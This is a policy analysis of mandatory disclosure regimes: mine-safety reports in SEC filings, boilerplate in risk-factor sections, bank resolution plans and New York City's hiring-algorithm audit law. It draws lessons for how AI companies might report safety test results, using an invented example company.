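Chicago Booth's article *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the comparison mines. Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent. Three of the four researchers worked at the business school.

The loss of productivity makes the other two figures more believable, because better record-keeping would not slow down a mine but safer working might. Operators report their own injuries and could underreport them, but citations, which government inspectors write, fell by a similar amount. The main weakness is the comparison group. Anything else that pushed only SEC-registered owners towards safety after 2010 would look like an effect of the financial reports.

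Christensen and his co-authors think the explanation is awareness. Investors routinely read SEC filings, but they may not have known about the safety agency's website or may have found its data hard to use. Mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the website as when it appeared on the website alone. Funds that invest on ethical grounds reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the citation appeared in both places.

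Other work makes the share-price explanation less certain than the fall in citations and injuries. An early draft of the same study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss after the filing of an imminent danger order at only 0.39 per cent. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to the safety incidents in coal companies' regular reports. The findings may be compatible, since a separate filing about one serious event is much easier to notice than a table in a quarterly report.

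### What made the figures usable

Fung and colleagues list five features that risk-disclosure systems of this type share: they are compulsory, their main purpose is to reduce risk, they use standard information, they name companies, and they require regular reports. The emissions and mining cases show why the last three matter so much to intermediaries.

Standard figures let a newspaper rank thousands of factories without understanding any one of them in depth. AI companies do not yet report test results that can be compared this way. Suppose Tern, the invented company, reports that people with its model scored 1.3 times as well as people with a search engine, and a rival reports that its model answered 61 per cent of a set of expert questions. An AI watchdog group could not tell from these results which model is more dangerous. A common unit would help, although people will use a convenient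 unit even when it measures danger poorly, as they do with pounds of chemicals.

Reporters can more easily turn a statistic into a story when it is tied to a named factory and company. They can visit the factory in Portland and ask Boeing to explain its figure, which they couldn't do with an average for the aerospace industry. The equivalent for AI is a result for a named model.

Regular publication dates give journalists an occasion to look and make gaps visible. Bennear could count the chemicals that vanished from the Massachusetts register only because factories had to file every year. If Tern's next system card left out the pathogen test, a reader would not know whether the risk had gone away or Tern had stopped measuring it. An easy remedy, based on the Massachusetts form, would be to ask the company why a result has disappeared. Answering should be compulsory, because factories left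 the question blank two-thirds of the time.

The mining study also shows that where facts are published can matter even when the facts are old. Investors reacted to a document they already used, from a company whose shares they could sell. Putting the safety records there worked because mine owners had to report countable events at identified mines. The same financial reports also contain long statements about the company's risks, mostly in prose, which reach the same readers.

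## Risk factors in company reports: how boilerplate forms

A company describes what might go wrong with its business in the risk-factor section of its annual report. American regulators have told companies for twenty years to keep this section specific, but much of it is still boilerplate.

Until December 2005, the SEC required risk factors only from companies about to offer shares to the public. It then extended the requirement to annual reports, asking for "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" and telling companies not to list risks that could apply to any company. The rule requires descriptions but no figures, so companies have a lot of freedom in what they write.

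### Why lawyers prefer broad warnings

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. To get full protection, a company must accompany the forecast with "meaningful" warnings about what could make it fail. If the warnings are good enough, a judge usually dismisses the suit before shareholders can demand internal documents.

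Suppose a maker of truck brakes forecasts that its sales will grow by 10 per cent, but they fall because of a fire at its main supplier, and its shareholders sue. If the company warned that "any disruption in supply" could hurt its results, that warning covers the fire, as it would a strike, a flood or a bankruptcy. If the company warned only that the supplier's workers might strike, the shareholders can argue that it never mentioned fires. The broad warning gives readers less information but gives the company a better defence.

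Congress's report on the 1995 law said that boilerplate would not qualify for protection. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tests whether judges follow that guidance, using 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on a company's warnings. Judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate if the warnings were longer and less specific. When judges did find warnings inadequate, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk, which is less likely with a long list. One judge dismissed a suit against Motorola partly because its risk factors ran "beyond eight pages". Another court accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording an appeals court had already approved.

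These are correlations among companies that had all been sued, and those with long warnings may have had better lawyers. But lawyers do advise clients to list generic hazards for this reason, according to *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner. It quotes Atkins calling risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

Companies also copy each other. In the lawsuit study, a director at one of the four largest accounting firms said his firm keeps a database of risk factors to help clients write their own. Wording that has survived a lawsuit or a regulator's review can therefore spread through an industry.

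An AI company has a similar reason to keep its safety framework vague. Once a law requires the company to follow its framework, as California's does, a regulator could accuse it of breaking any specific promise in the document.

### Scoring two statements

Here are two invented risk statements from the brake maker, each 25 words long. The generic one is:

> We depend on a limited number of suppliers. Any disruption in supply could have a material adverse effect on our business and results of operations.

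The specific one is:

> Harlow Steel of Ohio supplied 62% of our brake discs in 2025. A fire at its Dayton plant that March cost us about $4 million.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measure how specific such text is by using software to count seven kinds of detail: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Per thousand words, the score is:

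specificity = 1,000 × (number of such details ÷ number of words)

The generic statement contains none of these details. The specific one contains seven (Harlow Steel, Ohio, 62%, 2025, Dayton, March and $4 million), so it scores 1,000 × 7/25, or 280.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, add measures of repetition. They count a sentence as boilerplate if it contains a four-word phrase that at least three-quarters of all companies used that year, and as "sticky" if it contains an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. Assume that "a material adverse effect" is common enough to qualify, and that next year the brake maker reprints the generic statement but updates the figures in the specific one and drops the fire:

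| Measure | Generic statement | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| Specific details | 0 | 7 |
| Specificity per 1,000 words | 0 | 280 |
| Words in boilerplate sentences | 68% | 0% |
| Words in sticky sentences next year | 100% | 0% |

Software can apply these rules to thousands of reports. Its specificity scores had a moderate correlation (0.51) with the ratings that accounting students gave 94 risk-factor sections by hand.

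However, the software counts details even when they are unrelated to risk. The sentence "Our chairman, Ann Reed, opened our Dayton office on 3 May 1998" scores 250 but describes no risk. If a regulator rewarded high scores, companies could easily add details like these.

### What the scores show

Dyer and his co-authors examined 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The amount of text in boilerplate sentences tripled, as did the amount in sticky ones. Almost all of the growth came from three subjects on which new rules had come in: the valuation of assets, internal financial controls and risk factors.

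Risk-factor text differed from the rest of the report mainly in how little detail it contained and how much of it companies reused. These are the median figures, with text written to comply with particular accounting and disclosure rules left out of the comparison column:

| Measure | Risk-factor text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Specific details per 1,000 words | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 18.9 |
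| Words in boilerplate sentences | 29.4% | 23.4% |
| Words in sticky sentences | 85.9% | 64.8% |

The table probably makes risk-factor sections look less specific than they are. Dyer and his co-authors sorted paragraphs by vocabulary, and the words that marked a paragraph as a risk factor included "future", "ability" and "adversely". A detailed paragraph about the risks of one drug trial could easily have been sorted under another subject. Hope and his co-authors scored whole risk-factor sections, leaving out filler words, and found an average of 54 details per thousand words. But they too found these sections less specific than the rest of the report.

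The 2005 rule had its largest effect on companies with little to report. The riskiest fifth of companies, judged by how much their share prices moved, had already been describing their risks voluntarily, so their sections grew relatively little. The safest fifth added a lot of text, and it contained more boilerplate and fewer specifics than the riskiest fifth's. A company with few unusual risks still had to fill the section, and leaving a risk out was legally more dangerous than adding one. Annual reports from outside the United States, where the rule did not apply, showed no such growth.

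In *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, Miller (2017) advises caution about any single finding from such a broad study. Dyer and his co-authors take no position on whether the trends are bad. Repetition can be useful, for example when it makes an unusual passage easier to spot.

### Do investors learn anything?

Hope and his co-authors used 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 to test whether share prices move more when companies describe their risks more specifically. They measured the size of each company's abnormal return, up or down, in the three days around publication. Prices did move more when the risk factors were more specific, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4 per cent.

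To check whether specificity merely reflected some other feature of the companies, they compared each company's 2006 score with its share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed. They found no relationship, which makes it more likely that investors were responding to the text. Sums of money and dates had the clearest effect, while names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect on their own.

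Specific text also seems to help analysts. Analysts at Morgan Stanley give each share an optimistic and a pessimistic value, and a wide gap between the two should mean that the price is hard to predict. In a sample of 627 cases, a wider gap went with larger forecasting errors only where the company's risk factors were specific. This evidence comes from a single bank, but it suggests that analysts can judge a company's risk better when the company gives them details.

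Companies have a commercial reason to withhold those details, because competitors read annual reports too. Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors.

Even fairly generic sections contain some information. Hope and his co-authors cite Campbell and colleagues, who found that companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt risks, and that those that used more risk-related words later had more volatile share prices. But the lawsuit study cites research showing that share prices have come to react less to unexpected risk disclosures.

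More detail about a risk can make investors less cautious. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which specific text about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because it made the uncertainty feel more knowable. Specific text about the consequences did not have that effect.

### Edits as a signal

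Companies reuse most of their risk factors, so a change in the wording can be informative. It means someone had a reason to alter text that the lawyers had already approved.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared American companies' reports with those from a year earlier, over the period from 1995 to 2014. One of their four measures of similarity is:

similarity = words that appear in both texts ÷ words that appear in either text

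The paper illustrates this similarity measure with short sentences. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of the six different words they contain, so their similarity is 0.83. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" share only two of eight, so their similarity is 0.25.

The researchers then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most. This strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of share returns would predict. When they counted only changes to the risk factors, it earned 1.88 points a month, or more than 22 per cent a year. This is their highest estimate, and it is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points a month. About 86 per cent of the changes were negative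 in tone, and changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, but adjusted over the following six to twelve months as the bad news emerged in other ways. The study's main example is the medical company Baxter, whose February 2010 report mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the previous year's report. The description of possible costs related to the pump changed from "additional charges" to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move. In late April the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20 per cent in the two weeks around the articles.

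Inattention seems to explain the delay. Cohen and his co-authors cite a finding that investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it appears, although some will read it elsewhere. Where a larger share of investors downloaded the old report along with the new one, prices reacted sooner and drifted less afterward. The financial tables show last year's figures beside this year's, but investors have to compare the text themselves. Readers of safety frameworks could compare versions in the same way, as long as companies keep the old ones online.

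### What regulators have tried

The SEC reviews annual reports and sends a comment letter when it finds a problem. Hope and his co-authors describe one sent to Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, which had warned that economic conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. The reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and said it was unclear why the risk would be unique to the company.

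Such letters can affect companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies changed their risk factors after the SEC wrote to a leading company or to other companies in their industry. The changes probably made the text more specific, because the most common complaint in these letters is that the text isn't specific enough. A regulator with few staff can therefore influence many documents by criticising a few of them publicly. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny*, a dissertation, found that some companies disclosed more about their risks the year after they received letters about their risk factors.

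But the letters also encourage length and imitation. In a sample of two hundred letters, the lawsuit study found 57 in which SEC staff asked a company to add a risk factor and only 7 in which they asked it to remove one. It also found that companies were less likely to get a letter if their wording resembled that of others in their industry. SEC staff specialise by industry, so they may come to treat the usual wording as the standard. A company that wants to avoid a letter can therefore write something more specific or copy its rivals' wording.

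In 2020 the SEC changed the rule. Akin Gump's *SEC Votes to Adopt Rule Amendments to Modernize Disclosures* explains that companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones and put generic risks at the end under their own heading. If the section is longer than fifteen pages, they must also add a summary of up to two pages. Some companies just over fifteen pages shortened their sections to avoid writing a summary. Most of those that wrote one copied their existing subheadings into it, and there is no sign that investors benefited.

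The 2020 changes left the legal incentive in place, but the SEC may now address it. In January 2026, Atkins asked for public comments on the disclosure rules by April in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he argued in February that companies would focus on their distinctive risks if they no longer had to list almost every possibility to protect themselves from lawsuits. Stronger protection from lawsuits would remove a reason for padding, but it could also protect companies that had left out something important.

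### When the risk has already happened

Broad wording does not always protect a company. A warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it has already happened, and several courts have let shareholders sue on that basis.

In March 2018 Google discovered a software fault that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, allowed shareholders to sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

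The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it two weeks later without deciding the question.

Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, disagreed in 2015 when it rejected a similar claim against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, over drug residues in chicken from its Chinese suppliers. It reasoned that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future and would not infer anything from them about the present.

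The suits against Alphabet and Facebook depended on facts that were not in the companies' reports. Shareholders learned of the Google+ fault from the *Wall Street Journal*, which had seen an internal memo. They learned the scale of Cambridge Analytica's data collection from newspapers that had spoken to a former employee.

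## Bank resolution plans: documents a regulator can reject

Bank regulators can reject the resolution plans, or "living wills", of the largest American banks if they do not think the plans would work, and can restrict a bank's business until it produces a better one. By contrast, when the SEC objects to a vague risk factor, the company usually just rewords it. Living wills also resemble safety frameworks more closely than emissions tables do, because they describe what a company would do in an emergency that may never happen.

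### What a plan must show

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had no plan for bankruptcy when it filed on 15 September 2008. The filing led to the termination of more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, and staff had to piece together information from 2,700 software applications. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required large banks to explain in advance how they could go through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. The requirement first applied to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets.

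GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the confidential and public parts of each plan. The confidential part goes to two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. It covers the bank's legal structure, computer systems and ties to other firms. It also sets out the bank's strategy for bankruptcy, including the assumptions behind it, how the bank would keep critical operations funded, and what weaknesses it still has to fix. The public part only has to outline the strategy and give some information on the main subsidiaries and business lines. Europe's code for AI developers uses a similar split.

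Most large American banks chose a strategy in which only the parent company goes bankrupt. Suppose a parent has $30 billion of shareholders' money and $50 billion of long-term debt, and one of its subsidiaries loses $45 billion. The shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $15 billion. The subsidiaries pass to a new company and stay open, so depositors can still use their accounts.

This works only if the bank has prepared for it. If the parent relies on short-term loans, lenders can withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. If trading partners can cancel their contracts when the parent fails, the subsidiaries may fail too. To make its plan credible, a bank therefore has to change how it borrows, trades and organises itself, rather than just write a better document.

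If both regulators find a plan "not credible" or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank must correct it. If it does not, they can demand more capital or limit its growth and activities, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of the business. Neither regulator can impose these sanctions alone.

### From first filings to rejection

Eleven banks filed their first plans by July 2012. The regulators responded in April 2013 with guidance for the whole group. The banks filed second plans that October and third plans in July 2014, before hearing what was wrong with the second.

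The Federal Reserve and the FDIC responded to the second plans on 5 August 2014. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), many of the assumptions were unrealistic or poorly supported, including those about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. The banks had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy. The FDIC declared all eleven plans not credible, but no sanctions could follow because the Federal Reserve did not do the same. The two agencies did agree on five things the banks had to do, and warned that they expected to reject 2015 plans that fell short.

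The banks had some reason to complain. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) pointed out that this was the first company-specific feedback the group had received after three rounds of plans. A bank that does not know what its regulator objects to will find it hard to do more than lengthen last year's plan.

On 13 April 2016 both agencies carried out their threat and rejected the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced sanctions. Citigroup's plan passed, although it too had weaknesses to fix.

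The regulators distinguish deficiencies, which could make a plan unworkable, from less serious shortcomings. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) counts 18 deficiencies and 25 shortcomings in the 2015 plans of the largest American banks, in these areas:

| Area | What the bank has to work out | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | When and how its board would decide to file for bankruptcy | 13 |
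| Liquidity | How much cash each subsidiary would need, and where it would come from | 10 |
| Operations | How shared staff and computer systems would keep running | 9 |
| Derivatives | How to wind down its trades | 5 |
| Legal structure | How to simplify its subsidiaries and separate them for sale | 5 |
| Capital | How to absorb the losses | 1 |

The five banks had until 1 October to correct their deficiencies, and four did. Wells Fargo corrected its deficiency in governance but not those in legal structure and shared services. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) describes the penalty, which took effect that December. Wells Fargo could not set up new international bank entities or buy any non-bank company. If its next attempt also failed, the regulators would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016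 level.

Officials told CNN (2016) that the penalty was unrelated to the ongoing scandal over Wells Fargo's sales practices. The bank filed a revised plan, and on 24 April 2017 the Federal Reserve (2017) announced that the bank had fixed the remaining problems and that the restrictions were over. They had lasted a little over four months and had affected only expansion, so they probably cost the bank little. The threat of an asset cap, and eventually of forced sales, was more serious.

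### What changed inside the banks

The banks made most of the changes that anyone has counted between the warning of August 2014 and the plans of July 2015, before the regulators had jointly rejected anything. GAO went through the 2015 public parts of the eleven original filers and found that:

- at least nine had simplified their legal structure, for example by closing subsidiaries or leaving lines of business, or were doing so;
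- at least eight had signed an industry agreement that makes trading partners wait before they cancel derivatives contracts with a failing bank;
- at least ten had taken steps to keep shared services running, such as moving critical staff and systems into separate companies;
- at least ten had improved their ability to produce information quickly, such as where their collateral was;
- at least six had restricted what the parent could do, for example by not issuing debt that falls due within a year.

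These changes closely match the five demands of August 2014, and they go well beyond the wording of the plans. The first two rounds of plans had produced few changes of this kind, so the specific demands and the threat were probably what caused them. But GAO took the counts from the banks' own statements, and a bank could be counted after a single action. Other rules were pushing banks toward similar changes. For instance, the Federal Reserve had separately ordered each of the four foreign banks in the group to put its American subsidiaries under one holding company.

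Nine of the larger filers gave GAO cost estimates ranging from about $500,000 to $105 million per plan. The range is wide partly because the lowest estimate covered only outside advisers, while the highest included staff and new systems. Nearly all of the ten larger companies GAO interviewed said that some of the work had improved how they ran their business. Most of the fifteen smaller ones saw few or no benefits, and one called its plan simply another report to file. Regulators had given the smaller companies mostly general feedback, but these companies also had simpler structures and less to fix.

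A plan may not work in a real bankruptcy. It does not bind the bankruptcy court, and no court had tested the strategy in which only the parent fails. About half of the larger filers and outside experts GAO interviewed did not expect a failed bank to be able to follow its plan. Several thought the planning process was more useful than the plan itself, because the actual crisis would differ from the one the plan described.

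### What outsiders could learn

The public parts of the plans began as boilerplate. PwC (2015), an accounting firm, wrote that the early ones gave "essentially the minimum possible amount of information" that the rules allowed. GAO asked nine academics and credit rating agencies about the public parts filed from 2012 to 2014, and nearly all said these parts were uninformative or repeated information available elsewhere. GAO also read transcripts of investor conferences at five large filers. The companies generally did not mention their plans, and only three analysts asked about them.

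In February 2015 the regulators told the largest banks to publish more, including how they would deal with each main subsidiary and what steps they had taken to make bankruptcy easier. Most of the readers GAO had consulted thought the public parts of the next plans were better, and the counts of structural changes above depend on them. Some readers still wanted a standard layout to help them compare banks. One bank prepared for extra questions from shareholders but received none.

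Even the fuller versions left out what readers needed to judge whether a plan could work. In the public parts of their 2015 plans, the eleven banks generally said that they could go through bankruptcy without disrupting the financial system or needing taxpayers' money. Nine months later, both regulators rejected four of the eleven plans, and readers could not have told from the banks' assurances which four those would be.

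The regulators were not very open either. GAO found that they had not published their criteria for calling a plan "not credible", and nearly all of the eight large banks it asked considered the standard subjective. The regulators also treated their feedback as confidential, so banks could not discuss it with each other. They had excused 90 smaller filers, all foreign banks with limited American operations, from most of the requirements without publishing the criteria. Two academics told GAO that regulators were asking the public for too much trust after failing in the financial crisis.

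GAO's report is dated 12 April 2016, the day before the five rejections. The regulators published an account of how they assess plans alongside the rejections. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance notes that they also released their feedback letters for the first time, with limited redactions. The letters are probably more useful to outsiders than the public parts of the plans, because the regulators who wrote them had read the full plans and had no interest in making the plans look good.

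### The 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic failed in May. All three were among the thirty largest American banks, but their failures did not really test the Dodd-Frank plans. Signature and First Republic had no holding company, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent was below the size threshold, which regulators had raised in 2019.

The failures cast doubt on that threshold, which exempts some companies from filing a plan that regulators could reject. Most of the experts GAO interviewed for its 2016 report thought the failure of a smaller filer would not threaten the financial system, though Federal Reserve officials warned that several might get into trouble at once. In March 2023 the Treasury Secretary approved emergency assistance for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature to avoid or limit serious damage to the economy.

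The clearest response came in a separate FDIC rule that covers insured banks rather than their parent companies. The FDIC expanded the rule in July 2024 but has been cutting it back since April 2025, when it waived the requirement that banks plan around a hypothetical failure. FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the 2024 version had drawn the "wrong lessons" from the crisis, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*.

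In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to go much further. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) says the proposal would remove more than half of the required content. KPMG's *Resolution submissions FDIC proposal* (2026) says it would also cut the number of banks covered from 48 to 32 and end the FDIC's power under this rule to find a plan not credible. Staff would check only whether a bank had met the requirements.

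Hill argues, according to S&P Global, that banks have been writing "lengthy narrative plans" when the FDIC needs key facts that help it sell a failed bank quickly. He has a point, since a long story about an imagined crisis can easily become boilerplate. He also wants to charge lower insurance fees to banks that show they can give the FDIC fast access to their data and systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026). That would reward banks for something the FDIC can test. But a compliance check shows only that a bank has supplied the right information, and a plan that would not work could still pass. The FDIC's proposal does not affect the power to reject the largest banks' plans, because that power is set by statute in Dodd-Frank.

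### Trusting the regulator's reading

Regulators have hardly used their power to reject plans lately. According to GAO's 2025 report, they have found no deficiencies in the plans of the largest American banks since 2015, and only two in a foreign bank's plan, filed in 2021. Officials say the plans have matured, but regulators may have become more lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the evidence is in the confidential parts of the plans.

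The way the agencies classify weaknesses makes this harder. When only one agency considers a weakness a deficiency, they record it as a shortcoming. GAO found seven such cases. In the 2021 plans of the next tier of banks, the agencies again found optimistic assumptions, this time about the money that would be available in a bankruptcy.

An AI regulator with a similar power could probably make a company change more than its wording, if the regulator said exactly what was wrong. If Tern, the invented company, had to satisfy a regulator that its 300-hour attack on the filter was long enough, it might have to run a longer one. But the regulator would need a lot of expert staff. The Federal Reserve assigned 144 people to the eleven plans filed in July 2015, and it already supervised the banks that wrote them.

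The public would still depend on that staff's judgement. On 29 September 2026 the two bank regulators published their feedback on the latest plans from fifteen banking organisations. Sanneh (2026), in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, reports that the regulators doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but issued no formal deficiency to any of the fifteen. The public knows about the doubt because the regulators now publish their letters, but it would need to see the plan to judge whether American Express should have passed.

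## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: disclosure that companies could avoid

Bank regulators know which banks must submit a resolution plan, so they notice if one doesn't arrive. New York City has no list of the employers covered by Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Few employers have published anything, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

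The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex;
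- publish a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website;
- tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then press software vendors for fairer ones.

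### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it, for tools that select applicants, as:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose an insurer uses software to decide whom to interview. The software selects 120 of 400 men (30 per cent) and 78 of 300 women (26 per cent). The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The insurer's ratio is above that threshold, though Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum.

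If the software gives scores instead, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. That comparison can miss large disparities among the top scorers. If the insurer interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still get very few interviews.

Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, so the department's own example contains 23 ratios for one tool. The only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids such flukes but often excludes Indigenous applicants from the results.

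### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

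Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The sample also came from a list that included employers already known to have published reports, which may have made publication look more common than it is.

It would be easy to conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know this, and call the situation "null compliance". They give seven possible reasons why a document might be missing, and under the city's rule only some of them would be violations:

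| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
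| It sends notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but an outsider could not check without seeing how they make hiring decisions.

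### How an employer can exempt itself

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two firms buy the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the CV 30 per cent and a writing test 30 per cent. The second gives each a third. Only the first firm needs an audit, provided the second never uses the score to overrule the other criteria. Someone who applies to both firms is scored by the same software and can't see the weights.

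*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments from the final round of consultation before the city adopted the rule. Campaign groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Auditors who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

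A narrow definition has some merit, because a biased score does less harm if it has little weight in the decision, and the exemption gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But an employer can get the same exemption by describing its hiring process differently. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Whether a system is covered would then be much easier to check, because it would depend on what the product does.

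An AI company could write a similar exemption into its safety framework. If Tern, the invented company, promised to run its pathogen test only on models "substantially more capable" than the last one, Tern would decide which models qualified. If it published no test result for a model, readers could not tell whether the model was exempt or Tern had broken its promise.

### Why an employer might withhold an audit

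A single violation that lasted all year would cost an employer at most $547,500. A federal discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. An employer with a bad audit may therefore find it cheaper to break the city's law than to comply.

Some employers have probably avoided disclosure. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were that low. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, although it may have stopped using the tool.

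A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because an audit with 23 ratios is counted even if only one of them is low. But it does show that many companies publish unfavourable figures.

The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the insurer's software also rejected 100 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 78 out of 400 and their impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in this kind of worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as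 the others, 28 per cent could be below 0.8. The second figure is more realistic, but it is still much too high for a published ratio to prove that a tool is fair.

### What the auditors could see

The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in 2023 and heard that getting data from vendors was one of the biggest obstacles to auditing. Vendors worried about exposing their software, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the necessary data.

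Even with the data, an auditor has a lot of freedom. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half the population is. The rule forbids such guesses.

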